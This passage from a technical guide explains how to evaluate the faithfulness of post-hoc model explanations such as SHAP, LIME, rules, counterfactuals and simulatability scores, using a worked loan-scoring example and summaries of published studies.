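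Shortening an explanation can even reverse the decision it indicates. If the bank's notice has room for only two reasons, it keeps the Shapley values of 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. Together they raise the score from −6 to only −0.5, so the shortened explanation indicates approval for an applicant whom the bank denied. In probabilities, f(x) is 0.97 and g(x) is 0.38, so the local concordance is 0.41. Local concordance is therefore informative for shortened explanations, because it shows how much of the output depends on the omitted features.

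### Rules and profiles

A rule itself indicates an output for the cases that meet its conditions. To test the rule, the evaluator measures its precision, which is the share of these cases in which the model returns that output. The rule's coverage is the share of all cases that meet its conditions.

| Rule | Coverage | Precision | Share of denied profiles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and Q, so deny | 4 of 16 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
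| U and H, so deny | 4 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| U, H and D, so deny | 2 of 16 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| U, H, D and Q, so deny | 1 of 16 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

Adding the delinquency to "U and H, so deny" makes the rule always right but halves its coverage to 1/8. A rule that uses all four features covers only the applicant's own profile, so it is right by construction, like the sum of the Shapley values. Perfect precision means little unless the evaluator also reports coverage.

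A rule's precision also depends on who applies. Suppose 90% of the real applicants with a delinquency and many inquiries also have high utilisation and a short history. The rule "D and Q, so deny" would then be right for 90% of the applicants it covers, even though the model would be the same and the rule would still omit the interaction.

The delinquency and the inquiries have the highest Shapley values, while utilisation and credit history have the largest ablation effects. External correctness does not apply to either list, because a list of top features identifies what counted most for one applicant and does not imply that the bank denies everyone with those features. An evaluator who turned both lists into rules would score ablation at 3/4 and Shapley values at 1/4, but those scores would be for rules that neither method produced.

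The two fractions instead measure how likely a denial is when the listed features are present, which Velmurugan and colleagues treat as a test of sufficiency. An evaluator who calculates the fractions for a feature list should report them as a test of sufficiency.

Evaluators take the height of a partial dependence plot as the predicted output. In the loan model, the plot for utilisation has a height of −3.25 when U is 0 and −1.25 when U is 1, and the plots for the other features also stay below 0. All of the plots therefore predict approval for every applicant, which matches the model for 13 of the 16 profiles but is wrong for all three denials. A plot can thus agree with most of the model's decisions even though it predicts the same decision for everyone.

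### Coverage of rules and surrogates

A rule's coverage depends only on its conditions, so the evaluator can compute it without running the model or knowing which output the rule indicates. For example, "D and Q, so deny" and "D and Q, so approve" both cover a quarter of the profiles, although the first has a precision of 1/4 and the second 3/4.

Calculating a surrogate's coverage requires its predictions. One study in Velmurugan and colleagues' review measures coverage as the share of the training data on which the surrogate reaches a set level of accuracy. For the loan model, the surrogate built from Shapley values gives the exact score for the eight profiles in which U and H are equal, and a score 2 points too high for the other eight. Its coverage is therefore 1/2 if the evaluator tolerates errors of up to 1 point, and 1 if the evaluator tolerates errors of up to 2 points.

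These figures are not comparable with the coverage of a rule, because a surrogate's coverage already includes a test of whether its output is correct. For rules, coverage is separate from fidelity, as it is in the list of requirements by Dembinsky and colleagues.

### Telling the classes apart

In the third procedure, the evaluator generates an explanation for every case and trains a second model to predict the class from the explanations alone. If the second model predicts the class accurately, the explanations must contain information about it. The second model provides the output, so the explanations don't need to indicate one.

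Gramegna and Giudici (2021), in *SHAP and LIME*, tried this on about 139,000 records of small and medium-sized Italian companies, of which 27,200 were defaults. They trained XGBoost, a tree-based model, to predict default and explained its predictions on the 30% of records they had held back. They then trained random forests on the explanations and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the forest ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Over 50 repetitions, the AUC averaged 0.864 with SHAP values and 0.839 with LIME weights (p = 0.0035).

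These forests predicted whether companies actually defaulted, not XGBoost's outputs. The result is therefore evidence that SHAP values carry more information about default, but only indirect evidence about their faithfulness to the model. Measuring external correctness would require using the model's outputs as the target.

Even with that target, a high score would not show that the explanations attribute the output to the right features. In the loan model, the useless explanation that divides the total equally among the four features would pass. Every denied profile would get more than 1.5 per feature and every approved profile less, so the second model would separate the classes perfectly. SHAP values also add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, which gives them an advantage in this test regardless of their other merits.

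### Distance between decision boundaries

The fourth procedure, which Amparore and colleagues call prescriptivity, tests an explanation as a recipe for changing the decision. The surrogate g supplies the recipe. LEAF finds x′, the point closest to the original input at which g is exactly undecided between the two classes, and then runs the model f on x′. With a decision threshold of ½, the score is

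prescriptivity = max(0, 1 − 2 |f(x′) − ½|)

A score of 1 means that the model is also undecided at x′, so the two boundaries meet there.

Amparore and colleagues give an example in which a neural network assigns a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. They change the three features that SHAP ranks highest, including lowering systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, and the network's output falls to about 0.49, just below the threshold. They chose this case for its high prescriptivity. When they compared six kinds of model on one dataset, explanations were reliably prescriptive only for linear and logistic models, though SHAP did moderately well for random forests. LIME and SHAP did poorly for neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models.

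The score measures how close the output is to the boundary, not whether the decision changes. An output of 0.49 at x′ scores 0.98, but so does an output of 0.51, which leaves the patient classified as at risk. An output of 0.10 clearly changes the decision but scores only 0.2. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) proposes a version that does not depend on one fixed boundary because it compares the full sets of class probabilities from the model and the surrogate. This version measures how well the two agree at the changed input, so an evaluator who cares about changing the decision should count successful changes separately.

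Even a perfect score covers only one point on the boundary, and the surrogate may be wrong elsewhere. That point may also have values that no real input can have. For the loan applicant, the closest boundary point of the surrogate built from Shapley values has 0.70 for both utilisation and credit history, 0.55 for the delinquency and 0.62 for the inquiries. No applicant can have these values, because each feature is either 0 or 1.

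### Counterfactual validity

A counterfactual explanation directly states what the model would output for a changed input. It is valid if the model returns that output when the evaluator makes the change. "With low card utilisation, you would have received the loan" is valid for the applicant, but "Without the past delinquency, you would have received the loan" is not, because the score would still be 0.5.

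The test applies only to explanations that explicitly claim the output would change. Giving "past delinquency" as a reason for denying a loan is not a claim that the bank would have approved the loan without it. Calling the notice invalid because the score stays above 0 would be the same mistake as scoring a feature list as a rule.

Some counterfactuals make a claim about several inputs at once. In an example from Bodria and colleagues, the model predicts an income below 50,000 for someone with at most a college education, and the counterfactual is an education at master's level or above. To confirm this counterfactual, the evaluator has to query the model at every level it covers.

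Many methods find counterfactuals by querying the model until the output changes. These counterfactuals are valid by construction, so 100% validity does not show that the method is good. The test is more informative for methods that generate counterfactuals from a surrogate, or for counterfactuals generated before the bank retrained its model. A valid counterfactual may also change more than necessary. For example, removing all four problems would get the applicant the loan, but lowering utilisation alone would be enough.

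### Simulatability and leakage

A feature list or a paragraph of text may not indicate an output, but a reader can still predict one from it. Simulatability is the extent to which an observer, who may be a person or another model, can predict a model's output from its explanation. Because the observer supplies the output, explanations in words can be tested, but the score depends on the observer as well as the explanation.

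The test isn't valid if the explanation gives away the output. Anyone can tell from "the bank denied the loan because of a past delinquency" that the output was a denial, even if the reason is wrong. The observer may also be able to guess the output from the input alone.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, designed a score to deal with both problems. The observer, a language model called T5, predicts each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. The gain for a case is 1 if the observer is right only when it has the explanation as well as the input, −1 if it is right only with the input alone, and 0 otherwise. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. The score is the average of the mean gains in the two groups:

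LAS = ½ (mean gain for leaking explanations + mean gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. These 90 raise the observer's accuracy from 60% to 95%, while the other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 30.5 percentage points, but the adjusted score is only 12.5 points because it weights the two groups equally.

Leakage is not always a fault. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leak about 85% of the time for a set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time for a task about how two sentences relate. Such high rates make the adjusted score fragile, since half of it can depend on the 3% of explanations that don't leak. The adjustment also removes only the advantage of leaking more often. Among explanations that leak, the gain still includes any help the observer gets from the leaked answer.

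### Predicting answers to new inputs

Recent studies avoid most of this problem by asking the observer about a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced this approach, called counterfactual simulatability, for language models' explanations. It measured accuracy only when the observer had the explanation, so it could not show how much the explanation added to that accuracy.

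In the procedure from *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), an observer sees the original input, the model's answer and a new input, and predicts the model's answer to the new input. The observer then predicts again with the explanation added. Because the original answer is visible both times, an explanation that only repeats it adds no information.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the two accuracies into a normalised simulatability gain:

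NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The NSG is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% gives an NSG of 0.3. A negative value means the explanation misleads the observer. When accuracy without the explanation is high, the denominator, which is the possible improvement, is small and the NSG is less certain.

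The result can depend on which new inputs are chosen. Suppose the observer believes the two reasons in the bank's notice and expects approval whenever at least one of them no longer applies. Without a notice, the observer assumes the decision stays the same. The table shows how many of the model's decisions the observer predicts correctly when one or two of the applicant's four problems are removed.

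| New inputs | No notice | Notice naming D and Q | Notice naming U and H |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem removed (4 cases) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Two problems removed (6 cases) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| NSG over all 10 cases | | 0.38 | 0.88 |

If the evaluator removes only one problem at a time, the notice based on Shapley values has an NSG of −1, the worst possible result here. The same notice for the same model is helpful when tested over all ten cases.

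Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier studies for changing only one concept at a time, which cannot show whether an explanation captures interactions between concepts. If the change is too large, however, the explanation may not help an observer predict the new output. In an example they take from earlier work, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. This isn't enough to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't include the model's estimate of the bill's weight. Random edits can also produce inputs that make no sense, such as medically inconsistent patient records.

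### Evidence from language models

To avoid these problems, Mayne and colleagues took their new inputs from real data. They turned seven tabular datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, into written yes/no questions. Each new case differed from the original in at most two features. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers.

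Every model's explanations improved the observers' accuracy, by an average of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 37%. To test whether the explanations helped observers only by giving them information about heart disease, Mayne and colleagues also gave them explanations written by other models that had returned the same answer. A model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger, so part of the gain came from information about that particular model.

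For between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five observers predicted the wrong answer, a bad failure that averages don't show. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

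The size of the gain also depends on the observer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, all now well behind the frontier, helped observers predict those models' answers to modified yes/no questions on general knowledge. The explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The stronger model could already predict more answers without explanations. People also predicted more accurately with explanations.

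The kind of modification mattered too. When Hong and Roth added relevant facts to a question, the stronger observer was right 63% of the time without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. The weaker observer was right 41% of the time. Hong and Roth also warn that an observer may repeat the model's original answer. If most of the model's answers stay the same after the modification, such an observer scores well without using the explanation.

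Questions built from a table or a quiz are narrower than what people ask language models in practice. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

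They then asked an observer, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. As an explanation, the observer could consult the output of one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the conversation alone, and the same was true with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as observers. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never linked them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour came with an explicit statement of cause and effect.

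This does not contradict the positive results of Mayne and colleagues, because these tools describe a model's internal activity, whereas Mayne and colleagues tested what models write about their own answers. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts. Training models to write explanations of their behaviour gave mixed results.

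Mayne and colleagues treat a gain in simulatability as a measure of faithfulness, but Hong and Roth treat it as a measure of usefulness, because an explanation might help people predict a model without describing how the model reaches its decisions. The loan example supports Hong and Roth's view. If short credit histories and frequent inquiries always occur together in the bank's data, people can predict every decision just as well from an explanation that names the wrong factor as from one that names the right factor. The predictions from the wrong explanation fail only when the evaluator tests an applicant who has one factor without the other.

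## Testing whether the features named are the ones the model uses

Tests of internal correctness are meant to catch explanations that reproduce the model's decisions but name the wrong features. Velmurugan and colleagues found three procedures in use. Evaluators compare the explanation with the workings of a glass-box model, change the input and record how the output changes, or compare the explanation with another they treat as definitive, usually a full Shapley calculation.

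All three procedures need an explanation that singles out features, as attributions and rules do, so they cannot score a partial dependence plot. An evaluator could rank the features by how steeply their plots rise, but the score would then apply to the ranking rather than the plots.

### Comparison with a glass-box model

The evaluator trains a transparent model or writes one by hand, then works out from its structure which features produced a given output. The evaluator then runs the explanation method on the same model and compares its explanation with those features. An online catalogue by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with hand-set parameters among the models typically used. The evaluator can measure the match by similarity or by numerical error.

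In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2020) argued that agreement with the model's decision is too weak a test of an explanation. He therefore proposed generating transparent classifiers artificially, so that the reason for each decision is known by design.

The known reasons belong to the classifier that Guidotti's method generates, and they may not hold for another model trained on its outputs. This matters because evaluators also use the method to make datasets. The teex software tutorial *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations* ("g.t." stands for ground truth) combines a generated classifier with artificial data to produce observations, labels and correct explanations. A new model trained on such a dataset may reach the same labels through different features. An accurate explanation of the new model would then count as wrong.

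The evaluator also needs a rule for deriving the correct answer from the model, and the rule has to suit the method being tested. The loan formula, s = −6 + 4UH + 3D + 2.5Q, shows that the model uses all four features, but how much utilisation contributed to the denial depends on how contribution is defined. It is 4 if contribution means the change in s when utilisation is removed, and 2 if utilisation and credit history share their joint effect equally.

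Akhavan Rahnama, Butepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Local Model-Agnostic Explanations Using Ground Truth*, tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and found that, even for this linear model, the results depended heavily on how they had normalised the data. One likely reason is that the size of a coefficient depends on the feature's unit. The coefficient for income in pounds is a thousandth of the coefficient for income in thousands of pounds, although the model is the same.

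### Four methods on 35 transparent models

Velmurugan and colleagues ran their own glass-box study before writing the guidelines, testing LIME, SHAP and two less common methods, LINDA-BN and ACV. LINDA-BN generates small variations of the input and fits a Bayesian network (a diagram of how variables depend on each other) to the results. ACV trains a random forest to imitate the model, then looks for the smallest set of features that is enough to keep the output the same with high probability.

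The team used 14 public datasets, half for predicting classes and half for predicting numerical outcomes. They trained 35 models: decision trees, linear and logistic regressions, and naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature as separate evidence for a class. Because some explanation methods involve chance, the team generated five explanations for each input and combined them.

For a decision tree, the correct features were those on the path the input followed. For a regression, they were the features with the largest coefficients, and for naive Bayes, those whose values pointed most strongly to one class. Precision is the share of the explanation's top features that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct features that the explanation includes. The table shows the team's results averaged over the seven classification datasets, with precision before recall.

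| Model | LIME | SHAP | LINDA-BN | ACV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 0.51 | 0.24 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.35 |
| Logistic regression | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.11 / 0.70 | 0.26 / 0.38 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.11 / 0.79 | 0.23 / 0.32 |

LIME did better than SHAP on logistic regression and much worse on naive Bayes. The team attributed LIME's poor result to its linear surrogate, which cannot fit a curved relationship between a feature and the output. LIME was more accurate on datasets with many categorical features, which it varies differently from continuous ones. None of the four methods ranked the full list of features well.

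Some of the low scores result from how the explanations were scored. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its average. An applicant with an average income therefore gets a SHAP value of 0 for income, however large the coefficient. The team compared these values with the coefficients alone, and in a linear regression on student results, SHAP's precision was 0.08 and LIME's was 1.00. The team pointed out that SHAP values are not defined as a feature's importance to the model, so the 0.08 is not evidence that SHAP miscalculated.

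The low recall for decision trees has a similar cause. The team kept only features whose weight fell in the top 5% of the range between the smallest and largest weights. Suppose an explanation gives the four features on a tree's path weights of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2. The cut-off is 2.95, so only one feature remains and recall is 1/4, even though the explanation gave weight to all four. The team tried ten cut-offs, from 5% to 50%, and chose 5% because it most often gave the best agreement.

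LINDA-BN's output is closer to a feature profile than to an attribution, so the team had to derive feature weights from its network. They concluded that this oversimplified what the network shows. LINDA-BN's low precision is to be expected when a feature profile is scored as an attribution, which the later guidelines advise against.

The team had tuned ACV's random forest to reproduce the models' outputs closely, yet on average fewer than half of the features ACV named were correct. Part of the shortfall comes from inputs for which ACV found no set of features that met its probability threshold. Even so, ACV had good external correctness without good internal correctness.

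### From a transparent model to an opaque one

The team warned that an explanation method may do well on simple models and badly on complicated ones. In the loan example, suppose an evaluator tests methods on a simpler formula that replaces the interaction 4UH with 2U + 2H. Shapley values, LIME and feature ablation then all return 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, and all three get a perfect score. They disagree when the interaction is restored. Testing on a linear glass box therefore cannot show how a method handles interactions, which are a common reason for using a black box.

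An explanation method's failures on transparent models generalize to other models better than its successes do, if the evaluator knows what caused the failures. For example, LIME's linear surrogate will poorly fit any model whose output curves sharply near the input, whether or not the model is transparent. The team therefore suggests applying the findings to models that behave similarly rather than to models of the same type. A bank that suspects that its neural network relies on interactions between features should look for published comparisons that use transparent models with interactions, or test the method on a small formula of its own that includes them.

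The bank cannot run this procedure on its network, and if its model were transparent, it would have little need for a post-hoc explanation. Glass-box comparison can therefore help the bank choose between methods before deployment, but the bank needs another way to check the explanations it sends out.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test can use the deployed model. The evaluator replaces one or more features of an input with reference values, runs the model again and records the change in output. If the explanation for that input is correct, replacing the features it ranks highly should change the output more than replacing the others. Velmurugan and colleagues consider this the most practical of the three procedures for real applications.

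The test is valid only if the replacement removes the feature's influence. If most of the bank's applicants have many recent inquiries and the evaluator replaces each feature with its most common value, the denied applicant still has many inquiries, and the test shows no effect for a feature that the model uses. Replacement can also create an applicant who could not exist, which is a particular problem with tabular data.

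The evaluator must also record the output that the explanation describes. Removing the delinquency or the inquiries lowers the applicant's score but does not change the decision. A test that records only approval or denial would therefore show no effect for these two of the four features. That result would be fair only if the explanation describes the decision rather than the score.

### The correlation test on the loan model

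To get a single figure, evaluators often correlate the attributions with the effects of removing features. Bodria and colleagues describe a test of this kind, called "faithfulness", which is available in the software toolkit AIX360. Its scores run from −1 to 1. In the simplest version, the evaluator removes one feature at a time and puts it back before removing the next. With attributions aᵢ and falls in the score dᵢ, the correlation is

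r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(dᵢ − d̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² ]

where ā and d̄ are the averages. For the loan applicant, the falls in s are the ablation effects in the first row.

| Attribution | U | H | D | Q | Correlation with the falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| LIME-style linear fit, σ = 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.75 |

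For the Shapley values, the numerator is −0.8125 and the sums of squares are 0.6875 and 1.6875, which gives −0.8125 / √(0.6875 × 1.6875) ≈ −0.75.

The score is low because the removal test and the Shapley values measure different effects, not because the Shapley values contain an error. Utilisation's Shapley value of 2 is its average effect over all 24 orders of switching. Removing utilisation from the complete profile reproduces only its effect when it switches last, which is 4 in all 6 orders where that happens.

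The test is therefore valid for attributions that give the effect of removing one feature alone. The Shapley values' score of −0.75 measures only how far they differ from those effects for this applicant, not their faithfulness.

LIME's score depends on the width of its neighbourhood, because its coefficients approach the ablation effects (correlation 1) as the neighbourhood narrows and the Shapley values (correlation −0.75) as it widens. Removing features two at a time would reverse the ranking of the other two methods, giving correlations of 0.45 for Shapley values and −0.34 for ablation.

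The test suits Shapley values only if the features do not interact, which is quick to check. Removing utilisation and credit history together lowers s by 4, but their separate effects add up to 8, so they interact. If the joint effect equalled the sum of the separate effects for every group of features, each feature's Shapley value would equal the fall in s from removing that feature alone, and the test would be fair to both methods. With many features, the evaluator can check a sample of groups.

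Attributions can also be wrong when the correlation is high. Attributions of 3, 3, 2 and 1.5 understate every fall by 1 but still have a correlation of 1, because constant differences and differences in scale do not affect the correlation. If all the features have the same effect, the correlation is undefined because its denominator is 0.

### Comparison with exact Shapley values

The remaining procedure uses another explanation as the correct answer. Its typical users are developers of faster ways to approximate Shapley values, who run both the full calculation and their own version on some inputs and measure the difference between the results. The full calculation needs the model's output for every possible set of features, which means 16 sets for the loan model but more than a million for a model with 20 features.

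The procedure is valid only if both explanations estimate the same quantity, use the same reference and treat absent features the same way. Measured against exact Shapley values, feature ablation overstates the effects of utilisation and credit history by 2 each. The correlation is still −0.75 because the evaluator is comparing the same two lists of numbers as before. Either list would get a perfect score if the evaluator treated it as definitive, and the other would then fail.

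Velmurugan and colleagues give two reasons why the procedure is impractical in an application. An organisation that regards one method as definitive does not need another, and the definitive method often takes too much computing time. But the second reason weakens the first. A bank may lack the computing time to calculate Shapley values in full for every applicant but still manage it for a few dozen, which would be enough to check the approximation it uses for everyone else. That check would measure the approximation error, but it would not show that Shapley values were the right thing to tell applicants.

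### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

A feature can influence the score without being needed for the decision or being enough to produce it. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, turn both properties into probabilities. Let f be the model, y an outcome such as denial, and c a condition that a case z either meets, written c(z) = 1, or does not. Then

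probability of sufficiency: PS(c, y) = P( f(z) = y | c(z) = 1 )

probability of necessity: PN(c, y) = P( c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y )

Sufficiency is the share of cases meeting the condition that also have the outcome, and necessity is the share of cases with the outcome that also meet the condition. Watson and colleagues compare sufficiency to precision and necessity to recall.

Across the 16 loan profiles, a past delinquency has a sufficiency of 1/4, because the bank denies two of the eight profiles that include one. Its necessity is 2/3, because two of the three denied profiles include a past delinquency. High utilisation has a sufficiency of 3/8 and a necessity of 1.

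No single feature is enough for a denial. Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS, searches all combinations of features for the smallest conditions that reach a chosen level of sufficiency. If that level is 1, the loan model has two such conditions. Both include high utilisation and a short history, but one adds a past delinquency and the other adds many inquiries. Every denied profile meets at least one of them, so together they have a necessity of 1.

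Both probabilities depend on the set of cases the evaluator includes, which Watson and colleagues call the context. The sufficiency of a delinquency is 1/4 over all profiles, but it is 1 among applicants who already have high utilisation and a short history, because the bank denies everyone in that group who also has a delinquency. A reported sufficiency score is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator also states the context.

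The probability of necessity can mislead because it does not measure whether the model would make the same prediction without a given feature, which is what the firm in the second section asked. The delinquency is present in two thirds of denied profiles, but the bank would deny this applicant even without it. To answer the firm's question, the evaluator can keep the applicant's other features fixed and compute the probability that the model gives the opposite outcome when the feature is absent. This probability is 1 for utilisation and for credit history, and 0 for the delinquency and the inquiries. Watson and colleagues relate this version to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of a necessary cause.

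Necessity can also be high for a feature the model doesn't use. If 95% of applicants own a mobile phone and ownership is unrelated to the four features, about 95% of denied applicants own one too. Phone ownership would have a higher necessity than a past delinquency has in the 16 profiles. The evaluator can detect this by comparing a feature's necessity with its frequency among all applicants.

Attributions are a poor guide to which features are sufficient for a decision. The two features with the largest Shapley values for the loan applicant have a joint sufficiency of only 1/4. Watson and colleagues looked for the same problem in 50 cases from a German credit dataset and 25 emails from a spam dataset. For each number of features from one to nine, they compared the features that SHAP ranked highest with the best set of that size found by LENS. The LENS sets were more sufficient at every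 size. This is expected, since LENS searches for sufficient sets and SHAP does not, but it matters for anyone who interprets SHAP's top features as sufficient for the decision.

Even a method designed to find sufficient conditions may fail to find them. Watson and colleagues tested Anchors, which returns rules, on 100 credit cases with a minimum sufficiency of 0.9, and its rules fell below that level in 14% of cases. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that many common post-hoc methods do not reliably identify necessary or sufficient features. It also shows that necessary and sufficient features can differ, so an explanation that scores well on sufficiency may score badly on necessity, or the reverse.

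As in any perturbation test, the replacement value matters. In one of Watson and colleagues' examples, a neural network wrongly classed the text "read book forget movie" as a positive film review. The usual placeholder for an unknown word also got a positive rating, so replacing words with it would have been uninformative. Watson and colleagues instead used the word "plate", and replacing "read", "forget" or "movie" with it made the rating negative.

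LENS examines every combination of features, which becomes impractical when there are many. For the spam emails, Watson and colleagues reduced the text to ten components, such as the sender and the subject line, and tested those. A bank with hundreds of features could group them similarly, but would then learn only which groups were sufficient.

### Descriptive accuracy

An explanation may also state the direction in which a feature acts, or how features depend on each other. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2023) defines three requirements for such statements. They address cases such as a patient who learns that a high blood value contributed to a prediction of disease, works to lower it, and finds that the prediction would have been the same anyway.

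- **Naive descriptive accuracy.** For every feature named, at least one other value of that feature would change the probability of the predicted class.
- **Dialectical descriptive accuracy.** For every feature named as a reason for the prediction, all its other values would lower that probability. For every feature named as a reason against it, all its other values would raise it.
- **Structural descriptive accuracy.** Every relation between variables in the explanation is also part of the model's known structure.

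The definitions need discrete values, so income has to be sorted into bands. Even then, the dialectical requirement can be too strict. Suppose there are three bands and the probability of denial falls as income rises. For an applicant in the middle band, a lower income would raise the probability and a higher one would reduce it. Income then counts as neither a reason for the denial nor one against it, although the model uses it.

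Naive accuracy, like the correlation test, changes one feature at a time, so it can miss features that matter only in combination with others. Albini and colleagues give a toy example in which a classifier predicts a "problematic external event" from four economic indicators. SHAP gives currency devaluation a weight of 0.03, but changing this indicator alone leaves the probability of the event at 1. Albini and colleagues call the weight misleading, and it would mislead someone who planned to change only that indicator. But SHAP averages over combinations of features, so it can give weight to a feature that has no effect when changed alone.

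The requirement can even rule out explanations that name the true cause. When a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is adverse, and both are adverse, an explanation that names either factor fails, just as ablation fails to detect the penalty. Only explanations that name neither factor pass, and they don't explain the penalty.

Albini and colleagues also apply the naive and dialectical requirements to relations between variables. Both these versions and structural accuracy require explanations that state such relations. Suppose the bank's model first combines utilisation and credit history into an intermediate rating, then adds the delinquency and the inquiries. An explanation could state that utilisation affects the rating and that the rating affects the score. An ordinary attribution links utilisation directly to the score, so it violates structural accuracy even if the value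 it assigns is correct. Velmurugan and colleagues classify tests of single features under internal correctness and use "descriptive accuracy" only for tests of relations.

Because of this difference in form, LIME and SHAP must violate structural accuracy when a model has intermediate variables. Both did so systematically when Albini and colleagues tested them on Bayesian networks and chains of decision trees. The other violations in these tests are more informative. LIME often named features that had no effect when changed alone, which SHAP did not do in these experiments. Both methods often got the direction of an effect wrong by the dialectical standard.

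Albini and colleagues then applied SHAP separately to each step of the model's structure. This guarantees structural accuracy but not correct directions. They also built a method that keeps only the relations in the structure that pass the dialectical test, so it meets all three requirements by design. Using this method requires knowledge of the model's structure, which the bank would have for a chain of decision trees but usually not for a single neural network.

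## Choosing between faithfulness measures that disagree

A bank can use many measures to check whether its notices are faithful to its model, and its choice of measure can determine which notice scores best, even when the evaluator computes every measure correctly. In most common measures, as in the single-feature correlation test, the evaluator changes the input and records the model's response. The measures differ in which features the evaluator changes and which response counts in the explanation's favour.

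### Five common measures

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats an attribution as a prediction. If the evaluator subtracts a change I from the input x, the attribution φ predicts that the score s will fall by φᵀI, which is each feature's attribution times the change in that feature, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions:

infidelity = E[ ( φᵀI − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

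The average runs over a distribution of changes that the evaluator chooses. A perfect attribution has an infidelity of 0.

In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues published two measures for explanations that name a set of features R. They designed the measures for text, where the features are words or parts of words.

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the evaluator removes the named features, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when the evaluator removes everything else, so lower is better. Watson and colleagues' probability of sufficiency is a different measure, for which higher is better.

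OpenXAI, a benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, uses random noise instead of removal. Its two measures are the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU):

PGI = E| s(x) − s(x′) |, where x′ has noise on the k features with the highest attributions

PGU = E| s(x) − s(x′) |, where x′ has noise on all the other features

A higher PGI and a lower PGU indicate a more faithful explanation. OpenXAI plots each measure against k and reports the area under the curve, so the result does not depend on a single value of k.

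PGI resembles comprehensiveness but ignores whether the score rises or falls. Suppose the bank's model also subtracted 2 from the score of anyone with a steady job, and a notice listed the steady job as a reason for denial. Removing that feature would raise the score by 2, so comprehensiveness would be −2, which is worse than the 0 for a feature with no effect. The same change would increase PGI.

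### A reversal on the loan model

The applicant in the running example has all four adverse features and a score of 3.5. The reference values are zero, so removing a feature means setting it to 0. The table gives both measures from DeYoung and colleagues for every notice with two reasons.

| Features named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| U and H | 4 | 5.5 |
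| U and D, or H and D | 7 | 6.5 |
| U and Q, or H and Q | 6.5 | 7 |
| D and Q | 5.5 | 4 |

Removing utilisation and the delinquency lowers the score by 7, while removing the delinquency and the inquiries lowers it by 5.5, so {U, D} ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the delinquency and the inquiries lowers the score by 4, while keeping only utilisation and the delinquency lowers it by 6.5, so {D, Q} ranks higher on sufficiency.

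Comparing the notices with random ones does not help to choose between the measures. The average over all six pairs is 6.1 on both, so {D, Q} is worse than a random pair on comprehensiveness, and {U, D} is worse on sufficiency.

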